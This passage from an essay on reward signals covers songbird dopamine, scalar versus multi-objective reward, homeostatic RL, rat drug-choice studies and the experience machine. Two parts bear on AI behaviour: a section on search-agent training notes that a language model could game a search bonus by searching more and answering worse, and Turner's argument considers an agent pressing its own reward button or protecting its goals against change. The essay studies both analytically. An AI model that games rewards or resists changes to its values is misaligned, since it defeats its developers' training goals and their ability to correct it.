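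Byrnes's solution uses two reward signals. The part of the brain that controls the notes gets more reward for a better song, and the part that chooses between singing and foraging gets more reward for practicing when the song is bad. He says evolution found this solution, and he credits the idea to work by Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg. He also considers two alternatives. If the reward were for improvement, a bird that improved slowly would get little reward and might give up. Rewarding the bird for wanting to sing well would require genes that could pick out a complicated thought, which he considers unrealistic.

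A reader commenting on *Reward Is Not Enough* objected that a capable learner could discover for itself that practice will be rewarded later. The reader later withdrew most of the objection, but the argument does depend on how steeply the bird discounts future rewards and whether it can foresee its own improvement. A finch practices for about two months. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 per day, a reward 60 days away counts for less than 0.2 percent of its full value, which is too little to justify practicing today. If γ is 0.99, the reward still counts for more than half. A patient bird that could foresee its own improvement might therefore need only one reward, but a young finch probably lacks that foresight.

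The evidence that birds have a separate signal for whether to practice is weaker than the evidence for the signal that trains the notes. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic motivation for singing in songbirds is enhanced by temporary singing suppression*, found that finches were more motivated to sing alone after researchers temporarily stopped them from singing, and that dopamine regulated this motivation. So the urge to practice can change even when how well the bird sings does not. This is consistent with a separate signal, but it doesn't yet support Byrnes's rule that worse singing makes practice more rewarding.

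### When a female is listening

Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) tested how dopamine responds when a bird has several things to do (*Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*). They recorded from Area X and a neighboring part of the striatum not connected to the song system. Thirsty males learned that a light meant water was probably available, and the researchers also distorted the birds' song as before.

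When a male sang alone, all 19 recordings from Area X showed the song error signal, but only two of nine recordings from the neighboring region did. This is good evidence for Byrnes's claim that different parts of the brain can receive different teaching signals. The separation is only partial, though, because the light that signaled water triggered dopamine in both regions.

When a male sang to a female, he was less likely to go for the water, and the light triggered less dopamine. In Area X, the bursts after clean syllables shrank by about 64 percent. The dips after distorted ones shrank by 27 percent on average, with large differences between recordings. Dopamine in Area X rose sharply when the female called during his song. Her calls had much less effect when he was not singing, and recorded calls had no reliable effect. So the same pathway that signals how accurate the song is during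 practice responds to the listener during courtship.

### What the finch inherits and what it learns

In De Font-Reaulx's puzzle, the teaching signal must be simple and innate, while the goals people pursue may be acquired. The finch doesn't fit this division if Gong's model is right. The rule that a quiet circuit is good would be innate, but the song that quiets the circuit would come from the tutor. Two brothers raised by different tutors would have the same rule but get high rewards for different songs. The finch would therefore learn part of its reward function, not only its value function.

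The memory itself isn't wholly learned either. Makoto Araki and colleagues reported in 2016 that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches copied their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the silent gaps of their own species' song.

The experiments don't establish that a finch wants its song to be correct. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum can strengthen a mouse's choices without the mouse seeking it, and the song signal could likewise shape the notes without giving the bird a goal. The rise in motivation after a period without singing shows that finches want to sing, but not that they want to sing like their tutors.

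Song is also an unusually easy case because a finch has brain areas specialized for it and learns its template early in life. The template and the attempt are both sequences of sounds, so a circuit can subtract one from the other moment by moment. Gadagkar told Columbia's Zuckerman Institute that a big question is whether similar systems are at work when people learn to speak or play an instrument. Speech and music seem the most promising places to look, because a learner can compare the word or note they hear themselves produce with a remembered one. It is much harder to see what the brain would compare when someone is trying to bring up a happy child.

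## Artificial agents with several reward signals instead of one

Byrnes gave his imaginary bird two rewards because it had two kinds of decision to make. AI researchers disagree more broadly about whether an agent can learn everything it needs to do from a single numerical reward. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that it can, proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximize reward. In one of their examples, an agent gets a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to learn to recognize pebbles, understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and build a company.

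Silver and his coauthors argue that a single number can represent a weighted combination of the objectives of an agent that has several, so a method for maximizing one reward will also cover these special cases.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single reward is the special case, since a method that handles several rewards can also handle one. They also pointed out that a weighted sum of rewards rules out some sensible choices. Suppose an animal can spend the day at one of three places. The first has 10 units of food and no water, the second has 10 units of water and no food, and the third has 4 units of each. If food has a weight between 0 and 1 and water has the rest, the third place is always worth 4 and the better of the other two is always worth at least 5, so no choice of weights leads the animal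 to the only place with both food and water.

A designer could fix this example by making the reward the smaller of the two amounts, which is 4 at the mixed place and 0 at the others. So the example shows a problem with weighted sums, not with single-number rewards in general. But no single number can represent a strict priority, in which any gain in safety, however small, outranks any gain in speed.

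Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Natural selection in effect has one objective, reproduction, but it has produced animals that pursue food, water, sex and company without needing any idea of reproduction. Their needs differ in urgency, since they must respond to pain at once but can go hungry for hours or days. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an artificial agent trained on one number might likewise develop several internal rewards, but they think it is more practical for designers to build these in.

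Their practical argument is that people rarely get the weights right the first time. The engineers of a self-driving car must balance travel time, energy use and harm to people, animals and property, and they are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers. If the car keeps a separate estimate for each objective, someone can see which trade-off led to a bad decision and change it, often without retraining the car. The pebble collector also reminded them of the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Having several rewards doesn't by itself prevent this, because an agent that balances speed, energy and safety will still neglect whatever its designers left out.

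### Goals that one number can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked exactly which goals a single reward can express. They studied an older claim of Sutton's, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one reward. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The ranking also covers gambles between histories. They proved that a reward depending only on the latest observation and action can express the goal if, and only if, the ranking meets five conditions:

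- Completeness: for any two options, the ranking puts one above the other or treats them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event before two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1, and does nothing else to it.

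The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Together they let us assign every history a number, its utility. We could then define the reward for each event as the rise in utility it brings, but without the fifth condition, calculating that rise might require remembering everything that came before.

Some reasonable-sounding goals fail the test. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals that maximize one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit. Suppose that a taxi company wants the fastest service whose average safety score is not below zero, and has three routes:

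| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 10 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the safety rule. But if each taxi flips a coin and takes route C on heads, taking A on tails gives averages of 2 for speed and 0.5 for safety, while taking B on tails gives 5 and 0. Both plans obey the rule, so the company now prefers the plan with B. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward can express the company's goal.

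David Abel and colleagues described another kind of failure in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms and can press a red or a blue button in each. Its designer wants it to press different buttons in the two rooms and doesn't care which goes where. A reward that depends only on the room and the button can't express this preference. Red-then-blue and blue-then-red would both have to earn more than red-then-red and blue-then-blue. But each pair of plans uses every combination of room and button once, so the two pairs must earn the same total. A reward that also depended on the previous button would solve the problem.

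The theorem doesn't settle the dispute. Someone who thinks the taxi company's goal is incoherent will conclude that one number can express every rational goal, while someone who thinks it is an ordinary safety rule will conclude that the theorem's conditions are too strict. The theorem concerns what a designer can express with a reward, not what a learner trained on that reward will pursue.

### One value for each kind of reward

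The argument about changing goals is easier to test. An animal that was hungry yesterday and is thirsty today should not have to relearn its environment. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes a small change to temporal-difference learning that avoids this relearning. The agent learns a separate value function for each kind of reward, such as food and water. Each function has its own prediction error, calculated by applying the usual formula to that kind of reward alone.

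When the agent has to choose, it multiplies each value by the current need for that reward, mᵢ, and adds up the results:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

Suppose that there are two places. The left one has a food value of 2 and no water, and the right one has a water value of 3 and no food. An agent that has learned both pairs of values chooses as follows:

| Need for food | Need for water | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
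|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Left |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Left |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Right |

When hunger gives way to thirst, the choice flips at once. The agent has learned nothing new and has only changed the weights.

A learner with a single value for each place would get stuck when its needs changed. If it learned while hungry, it has stored 2 for the left and 0 for the right. Once it is thirsty, it still goes left and gets nothing it needs. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the left falls to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, but stays above the 0 stored for the right. The learner comes to prefer the right only if it happens to go there, perhaps through random exploration. One such visit raises the value of the right to 1.5.

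Millidge and colleagues found the same difference in a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, only one of which was valuable at a time. When they changed which object was valuable, the agent with separate values recovered quickly, while an ordinary temporal-difference learner had to start learning again. A third agent did about as well as the one with separate values by storing how often each square leads to each of the others, which lets it work out values for any new set of rewards. It had to store 1,296 numbers, while the agent with separate values stored 108 for its three value functions, one for each kind of object.

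The model also reproduces how salt-starved rats are suddenly attracted to a lever that had predicted salt when they found it disgusting. This requires assuming that the rats' brains were already tracking salt as a separate kind of reward, because the method can reweigh only the rewards that the agent has been tracking.

There is some evidence that the brain may also use several reward signals. Millidge and colleagues reanalyzed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in a monkey that received juice or banana. For seven of them, the response to a cue depended on the kind of reward as well as its value. Most neurons seemed to carry a mixture of signals for the two rewards, but the researchers showed in a simulation that a network can still learn the right values from mixed signals. They call the test preliminary, and data from one monkey are not enough to establish the theory.

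### Values learned under the old behavior

In the example with two places, the agent's later choices don't matter, because it gets its food or water as soon as it arrives. Usually they do matter, because a learned value is accurate only while the agent keeps behaving as it did during learning, and its behavior changes when its needs change.

Suppose the right side now leads to a fork, with food worth 3 down one path and water worth 3 down the other. The left side has food worth 2 and water worth 1. While the agent is hungry, it goes right and takes the food path nine times in ten. It therefore learns that going right is worth 2.7 in food (nine-tenths of 3) but only 0.3 in water. When it becomes thirsty, it compares 0.3 on the right with 1 on the left and goes left, although there is more water on the right.

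If the thirsty agent started at the fork, it would choose correctly, because it has learned what lies down each path. It makes its mistake at the earlier choice, where its estimate depends on what it used to do at the fork. Going right once would correct this mistake. The agent would take the water path, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the water value of going right would rise to 1.65.

So separate values allow an instant change of preference but don't guarantee the best choice for the new need. The agents in the simulated room also needed some retraining after each change. Millidge and colleagues attribute this to the agents having had too little experience to estimate the values exactly, but another likely cause is that the values depend on old behavior. A planner would avoid this problem at the fork by working out what it would do there in its new state. *Optimal composition of multiple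 value functions*, a preprint on dopamine, presents both the inefficiency of learning only about one's current behavior and the difficulty of learning several rewards at once as challenges to the standard theory.

Need may also affect how much an animal learns. Fish that first met a cue when hungry later preferred it to an equally palatable alternative much more than fish that first met it when full. Millidge and colleagues therefore have a second version of their model that multiplies each prediction error by the current need. If the need for water is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.5, a first visit to the right raises its water value to 0.3 instead of 1.5. Learning would be slower, but after 50 visits the agent would still have learned more than 99 percent of the value. If the need were zero, it would learn nothing, and its preference could not reverse when it became thirsty.

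### Reward as the relief of a need

The weights in Millidge's model change with need, but the model doesn't calculate what the need should be. Homeostatic models calculate it from how far the body is from a healthy state. Each variable, such as sodium level, has a setpoint. The further the body is from its setpoints, the stronger the drive, and an action's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive.

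van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, score a bodily state as minus half the square of its distance from the setpoint. If an animal is 5 units short of water, drinking 1 unit raises its score by 4.5, and drinking 5 raises it by 12.5. Drinking 10 units earns nothing, because the animal ends up 5 units over instead of 5 units short. For small amounts, the reward is roughly the need multiplied by the amount, as in Millidge's model. An agent that got a fixed reward for every unit would have no reason to stop at 5. Yoshida and colleagues found something similar in simulations, according to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024): rewarding an agent simply for capturing food did not lead it to regulate its body.

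Food and drink take time to reach the blood, but dopamine responds to a taste almost at once. To account for this, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, assume that the animal uses taste to estimate how much a drink will help. Their simulated sodium-deprived rats learned to choose sodium chloride over potassium chloride. But they chose lithium chloride about as often as sodium chloride, as real rats do, because the two taste alike to a rat that has not yet felt their different effects. The model's reward signal is meant to reflect the body's need, but it tracks a taste that usually accompanies relief of that need.

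Duriez and colleagues fitted their simulated rats to the real animals' preference for sodium over potassium and gave lithium the same starting estimate as sodium, so the behavioral match is partly built in. The match to the dopamine recordings is better evidence, since they did not fit the model to that data. In both the model and the animals, the response to the taste of sodium grew with deprivation and shrank as the need was met.

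### Agents divided into modules

Homeostatic models have to combine several needs at some point. They can add the needs into one reward before the agent learns, or train a separate learner for each need and combine the learners' preferences when the agent acts. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*.

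Dulberg and colleagues' agents moved around a grid with four resources in different places. Each agent had four internal levels that started at 0.5 and slowly ran down. The setpoint for each was 5. One kind of agent had a single neural network trained on the reduction of its total drive. The other had four smaller networks, each trained on one need. Each of the four networks scored the possible moves, and the agent added up the scores and usually took the move with the highest total. The two kinds of agent had about the same total number of adjustable parameters. Both used the discount factor that had worked best for the single network, which if anything gave that network an advantage.

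The single network could keep its levels close to the setpoints, but only after a long period of random exploration early in training. The modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need made the agent explore in ways that helped it meet the others. When hunger sends the agent to the food, the network responsible for water also gets experience of a part of the grid where it would not have sent the agent.

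Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. The modular agent kept regulating the other three levels, while the single network was badly disrupted and did not clearly recover.

Part of this result may come from how the single reward combined the needs. The formula raises each deviation to the fourth power, adds them up and takes the square root. If food is 4 units short and everything else is at its setpoint, gaining one unit of food gives a reward of 7. If another level is also stuck 15 units too high, the same unit of food gives only about 0.4, because the stuck level dominates the total. The modular agent's food network still gets 7. The reward for food would not have shrunk if the single reward had been a sum of separate terms for each need, so the experiment doesn't show that every agent with a single reward would fail.

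The same team reported in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) that the advantages held in changing environments and as the number of needs increased, though these results come from simulated worlds. The agent still adds up the needs when it acts, which produces a single ranking of the possible moves. Modularity also has a drawback, because each network in the 2022 design learns as if it would choose all the later moves itself. But it shares control with three others, so it can overestimate how well its own need will be met.

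### Byrnes's case for a single sum

Byrnes defended the idea of a single reward signal in reply to a reader who suggested that human values come from several independent systems. He argues that a person deciding between the couch and the gym can do only one of them, so the brain has to weigh all the considerations against each other. A single reward signal is the only way of doing this that makes sense to him. He speculates that even a bacterium may have to combine food and toxins into one measure of how well it is doing.

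He also argues that a single reward doesn't make an agent pursue one thing to excess. The designer can give each drive diminishing returns, for instance by making the reward log(eating) + log(social status). If an agent has 10 hours to divide between the two, nine hours of eating and one of socializing give a reward of about 2.2 using natural logarithms, while five hours of each give about 3.2. Without the logarithms, both would give 10. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*, an essay on AI alignment, recommends a similar combination, with penalties that grow with the distance from a target for needs that have a right amount, and diminishing returns for goals that have no upper limit.

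This is compatible with his two rewards for the bird, because eating and socializing compete for time, whereas shaping a note and choosing when to practice do not.

In the discussion of *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay on controlling AI agents by changing what they value, a reader asked why a single reward couldn't simply depend on hunger. The reply was that it could. An agent that observes its own hunger can learn what to do when it is full and when it is hungry, so a single reward can produce balanced behavior. But an agent that has to learn each state from experience could not match the salt-starved rats, which faced a need they had never had before. A planner could match them even with a single reward. The rats are therefore stronger evidence against storing only one learned value for each situation than against having a single reward.

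### A search bonus for language models

The same choice arises when developers train language models. They may want a model to give correct answers and find good evidence for them, and the simplest method is to score each and add the scores. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with search agents, which look up information before they answer. In one set of training conditions, the reward was the answer's F1 score, which measures how closely it matches the correct answer, plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding relevant material. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

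The bonus is useful when the answers alone give the model nothing to learn from. Suppose the model gets a question wrong on all five attempts. If training strengthens the attempts that did better than the group's average, five scores of zero change nothing. But if the search scores are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and the bonus is a quarter of the search score, the first attempt earns 0.1 more than the average and the last two earn 0.05 less. The model can then learn to search better before it can answer the question.

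The bonus can also push training the wrong way. An answer with an F1 score of 0.6 and a search score of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.65, while a worse answer with an F1 score of 0.5 and a search score of 0.8 gets 0.7. If these were the only two attempts, training would strengthen the worse answer. The bonus's weight of 0.25 limits the damage, because a completely wrong answer can never get a higher reward than a perfect one. But an answer can have an F1 score almost 0.25 lower than another's and still get the higher reward, so a model could raise its reward by searching more and answering less well.

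Before training any model on the combined reward, the researchers tested several weights for the bonus on 3,840 saved attempts, in groups of five. They counted how often the bonus reversed the order of two attempts with different answer scores, and how often it turned encouragement into discouragement or the reverse. This is a sensible way to choose a weight, but it measures the training signal, not its effect on the model. A model trained on the sum might learn to search just for the bonus, and attempts made before that training could not reveal this. One test would be to include the correct answer in the question, so that searching could no longer improve the answer, and compare how much this model and one trained on answer scores alone still search.

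## People and rats that refuse the drug, and people who refuse the pleasure machine

Olds's rats almost stopped eating when they had to choose between food and brain stimulation. But most rats will give up cocaine for a sweet drink, even though cocaine, like the stimulation, acts on the brain without any of the things that normally produce reward, and releases more dopamine in the ventral striatum than natural rewards do.

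### Cocaine or sweet water

Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats two levers. One delivered 0.25 milligrams of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave the rat 20 seconds to drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rat first tried each lever twice to learn what it did. It then chose between them eight times, ten minutes apart, each time giving up the other reward.

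The rats had never had either reward before. They preferred the saccharin lever from the second day, and in the end 94 percent of them chose it over cocaine. Thirst doesn't explain this preference, because rats preferred cocaine to plain water. The cocaine was also strong enough for them to notice. When only the cocaine lever worked, rats came to prefer it, and even the rats that preferred saccharin ran around after each dose of cocaine, more so as the days went by.

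Lenoir and colleagues then tried to reverse the preference. They raised the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. They delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds, because it had been arriving before cocaine took effect, which takes about six seconds. They also required eight presses instead of two for either reward. The rats still preferred the sweet water each time. Another 11 rats had access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, and their daily intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams, a pattern that researchers treat as a sign of addiction. After ten days of choosing between the two rewards, none of them preferred cocaine.

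To measure how strongly rats preferred sweet water, Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, kept cocaine at two lever presses and raised the number of presses required for the water. Rats chose the two equally often when the water required about eight times as many presses as the cocaine, and at 16 times almost all of them switched to cocaine. The researchers also pooled five years of their laboratory's choice experiments. Only 16 of 184 rats preferred cocaine, and the share stayed below 15 percent even among the rats that had taken the most cocaine. Only three of the 16 kept choosing cocaine when they were hungry and could have had sugar instead, which is the behavior that looks most like human addiction.

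The usual test of how much an animal values a drug requires more presses for each successive reward and records the most the animal will make for one reward. Cantin and colleagues found that 29 rats would make about twice as many presses for cocaine as for sweet water, yet most of the same rats chose the water when offered both. Cocaine is a stimulant, and doses in quick succession make a rat press harder. When the researchers added a ten-minute pause after each reward, the number of presses rats would make for cocaine fell to about the number they would make for the water. So effort, a common measure of "wanting", can be partly an effect of the drug itself.

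These results count against the idea that an animal wants whatever produces the largest dopamine signal. In Redish's model of addiction, the value of a cocaine lever rises with every dose, so cocaine should eventually become more valuable than any ordinary reward. Cantin and colleagues tested 12 rats that had each taken about 1,300 doses of cocaine. When both levers were available but neither delivered anything, the rats pressed the lever for the sweet reward more than the cocaine lever.

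The rats seem to treat cocaine as a reward that ranks below the water. They had cocaine every day before they chose, and they switched to it when the water took more work to get, so the results don't show that they were protecting themselves from addiction.

### Drugs or company

Rats also tend to choose company over drugs. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug and time with another rat. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA, 2018), where Venniro worked, reported that the animals consistently chose company over heroin or methamphetamine. This held for both sexes, at different doses, and for rats with high scores on tests modeled on the psychiatric criteria for addiction. Venniro's group later found the same preference over cocaine. According to *What does a dollar mean to you?*,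 a review of treatments that pay people to stay off drugs, every rat chose company every time unless the researchers delayed the meeting for long enough or attached a punishment to it.

A rat that turns down heroin to spend time with another rat is choosing between two rewards. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* reports that rats would work for artificial activation alone of the neurons that respond when a rat meets young rats. Company is therefore a reward in the same sense as the current in Olds's experiments, and we can't tell from the rat's choice whether it wants the other rat or the signal that the other rat sets off.

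### How many people become dependent

Cantin and colleagues suggest that most rats are resilient to addiction, as most people seem to be. The best figures for people come from a large US survey. Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues (2010), in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence*, used it to estimate how likely a person who has tried a drug is to become dependent on it. Drug Policy Facts, a reference website, quotes their estimates:

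| Drug | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some time in life |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% |

The estimates don't cover heroin. *Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use* gives lower figures from an older survey of Americans aged 15 to 54, about 32 percent for tobacco and 15 percent for alcohol. One likely reason is that the older figures count people who had already become dependent, while the lifetime estimates also include people expected to become dependent later.

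After ten years, the risk of dependence is almost the same for nicotine and cocaine, but the lifetime risk is more than three times as high for nicotine. Perhaps many cocaine users stop, while people keep smoking for decades. If so, the risk depends on how long people take a drug as well as on what it does to the brain.

It is hard to tell whether people who avoid dependence are resilient or just didn't take enough. Cantin and colleagues point to a survey by Lee Robins of American soldiers who had used heroin regularly in Vietnam, some of them until they were physically dependent. About 90 percent stopped when they came home and stayed off it. The soldiers had few other comforts in Vietnam, much like a rat whose only lever delivers the drug. Parkinson's patients are another useful group, because their medicines raise dopamine activity for years. Fewer than 10 percent start taking the medicine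 compulsively.

Most people who receive a strong artificial reward signal don't organize their lives around it, but a minority do. Any account of motivation has to allow for both.

### From refusing a drug to protecting one's goals

AI safety researchers have taken more interest in people who refuse a drug they have never tried. Alex Turner, who studies how to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, discusses them in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Some textbook learning methods are guaranteed, under certain conditions, to find the behavior that earns the most reward. Turner argues that if this guarantee applied to people, their own learning would force them to become drug addicts.

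Suppose that a drug worth 1,000 is 100 days' travel away, that nothing else along the way matters, and that the discount factor γ is 0.99 per day. Value iteration goes through every possible state repeatedly, passing value back from each state to the ones that lead to it. Eventually it gives the traveler's present position a value of about 366 (1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰), and the traveler sets off. Real people don't learn this way because they never visit most possible states, and trying every possible action even once would soon kill them.

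This explains why a drug has no pull on someone who has never come across it. It doesn't explain why people who know exactly what a drug does still refuse it. For this, Turner offers an argument that we can set out in five steps:

1. Past rewards have given a learner certain values, such as caring about its dog.
2. When the learner considers a plan, it predicts the result and judges it by the values it has now.
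3. It predicts that taking the drug would make it care more about the drug and less about the dog.
4. By its present values, a future in which nobody looks after the dog is bad.
5. It therefore avoids the drug, which never gets the chance to change its values.

Turner thinks people usually don't wirehead because they foresee that it would change what they care about, and he expects the same of many AI systems. A robot that had learned to care about putting away trash would foresee that pressing its own reward button would make it care about the button, and that it would then leave the trash where it was. The argument applies only if the robot has other values and can foresee such changes before it can reach the button. Turner compares keeping the button out of reach until then to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib.

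Byrnes uses people who avoid addictive drugs as an example of the same process. Their reward function would rate the drug as good, but their learned value function rates it as bad, and the value function determines what they do. Some people go further. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which causes nausea if they drink, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the receptors that opioids act on. Byrnes describes this as people editing their own reward function to match their value function. The woman with the thalamic electrode did something similar when she begged her family to limit her access to it.

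The argument depends most on its second step. In the discussion below his essay, Turner describes an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and could now go through a maze to get a blueberry worth 100. He argues that a smart agent would stay out of the maze, because the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries and it would end up with fewer raspberries. Jacob Cannell replies that an agent that can predict how the blueberry would change it can also predict the reward of 100, and will go and get the blueberry.

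Each of them is right about a different kind of agent. An agent that judges plans with a value function that has only learned about raspberries stays out of the maze, because it gives the blueberry no value and counts the missed raspberries as a loss. An agent that judges plans by the reward it predicts enters the maze. Assuming step 2 can't tell us which kind of agent a person is, so we need to look at choices that the two kinds would make differently.

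### A drug that doesn't pay

An agent that cared only about long-run reward would still refuse most dangerous drugs, so refusing a drug doesn't show that an agent cares about anything else. Suppose a drug gives a reward of +10 on the day the agent takes it and −2 on each of the next 30 days, and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per day. The discounted loss over those 30 days is 2 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99³⁰) ≈ 51.5. The drug's total value is about 10 − 51.5 = −41.5, so the agent refuses it.

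The answer changes with the agent's patience:

| Discount factor γ | Cost of the bad month | Value of taking the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.7 | +5.3 |
| 0.9 | 17.2 | −7.2 |
| 0.99 | 51.5 | −41.5 |

The agent accepts the drug if γ is below about 0.83. The choice also depends on how likely the bad month is. If it follows only one time in five, a patient agent with γ at 0.99 expects to lose 0.3 and is almost indifferent. A reward maximizer could therefore avoid one drug and try another, as people do, without wanting to protect its values.

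Taking disulfiram doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. A person who expects to be impatient tonight, and will then consider only the +10, has a good reason this morning to take a pill that will make drinking unpleasant. That reason is the −41.5, and it applies whether the person cares about the dog or about long-run reward.

To separate the explanations, we have to remove the cost:

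| Offer | Agent that maximizes long-run reward | Agent that protects its present goals |
|---|---|---|
| A drug followed by a bad month | Refuses | Refuses |
| A drug with no bad month that makes it want only the drug | Accepts | Refuses |
| A drug with no bad month that leaves its goals alone | Accepts | Has no goals to protect by refusing |

No known drug fits the second row reliably, so the evidence has to come from asking people about imaginary offers.

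### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known imaginary offer, a machine that could stimulate people's brains to give them any experience they wanted. They might, for example, believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their heads. They could choose their experiences in advance, but once inside they would not know they were in the machine. Everyone could plug in, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after others.

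Nozick thought that we would refuse the machine because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have those experiences. Unlike a drug, the machine leaves a person's goals unchanged but only appears to satisfy them. Someone inside it still wants to write a novel and believes that she is writing one. The choice to enter or refuse the machine therefore bears more directly than the choice to take a drug on whether people pursue rewards or the things that normally bring them.

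In a survey that Dan Weijers published in 2014, 84 percent of respondents refused Nozick's offer of life in a pleasure machine. If people wanted only pleasant experiences and took the offer at face value, hardly anyone would have refused.

Some people may refuse the experience machine just because they prefer the life they already have. To test this, Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along, by mistake, and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 percent chose to stay. The figure was 87 percent when he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50 percent when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The promise of a glamorous life did not make students more likely to leave than being told nothing.

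De Brigard's results are stronger evidence against Nozick's claim that people insist on contact with reality than against the idea that people protect their goals. Someone who has spent her whole life in the machine cares about the friends she has made there, and she would lose them by leaving. The argument from refusal predicts that she will weigh these attachments when deciding whether to leave, and so will show some loyalty to the status quo. This makes the argument harder to test, because attachment to particular people and a plain dislike of change both favor staying.

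Weijers tried to remove the influence of the status quo. He asked people whether the machine or reality would be better for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in each and had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. He told them to ignore the effects on anyone else. About 55 percent chose the machine. Some people who refused the original offer also worried that the machine would break down, although Nozick's readers are supposed to assume that it works.

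In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, about 29 percent of respondents would enter the machine, 53 percent would take a pill that gave the same kind of pleasant experiences, and 89 percent would take a pill that improved how well they functioned in general. So part of the resistance to the machine is to its physical setup, such as the tank and electrodes. The last result also suggests that few people object to altering their brains if the change helps them do what they already want to do.

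People may also refuse the pleasure machine because they think others would disapprove of accepting. Survey respondents lose nothing by rejecting a machine that doesn't exist, and choosing real life over artificial bliss sounds admirable. Byrnes has proposed that people get an immediate reward from imagining how they look to friends and to people they admire. If he is right, refusing the machine could itself be rewarding, so even someone driven by reward would refuse. Another hypothetical question can't rule this out, because respondents might be proud or ashamed of any answer they give. Offering people a real machine that they could enter in private would be a better test.

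### Pleasure and the rest of what people want

Cannell raises a different objection in his reply to Turner. He accepts that people often avoid very rewarding things like drugs, through something like the process Turner describes. But he thinks pleasure is only one part of what people value, and that in their long-term plans they aim more for empowerment, roughly the power to influence what happens to them later. A person who enters the machine gives up that power. On this view she can refuse the machine without going against her reward function, because the machine provides only part of what that function rewards.

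This is a good objection to treating pleasure and reward as the same thing, and the experiments on "liking" and "wanting" are also evidence against doing so. How much it weakens Turner's argument depends on what empowerment means. Nozick's machine could supply the feeling of being in control, along with whatever brain activity goes with that feeling, so people who want only the feeling should accept the machine. If people want actual control, they are pursuing something in the world rather than the signal it produces, which is close to what Turner claims.

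Turner concedes that people sometimes want the reward signal itself. He thinks most people who weren't very hungry would rather have the pleasure of eating a pizza, with no actual pizza, than eat one without enjoying it. He also accepts that some people care strongly about reward for its own sake, and he counts them as the best remaining evidence that a trained agent could too. This fits the surveys, in which between a sixth and a third of respondents would enter the machine as Nozick described it and about half would take the pill. That is too many people to dismiss as having misunderstood the question.

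The people who still refuse after these changes are the best remaining evidence for the argument from refusal. About 45 percent preferred reality for the stranger in Weijers's scenario, and 47 percent turned down the pill that Hindriks and Douven offered. Some of them may have disbelieved the offer or wanted to look good, but it's unlikely that all of them did. If they meant what they said, a brain that learns from reward signals can produce a person who wants other things more than those signals. The surveys don't show how often this happens, or whether an AI system trained by a different method would turn out the same way.

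### Whose goals

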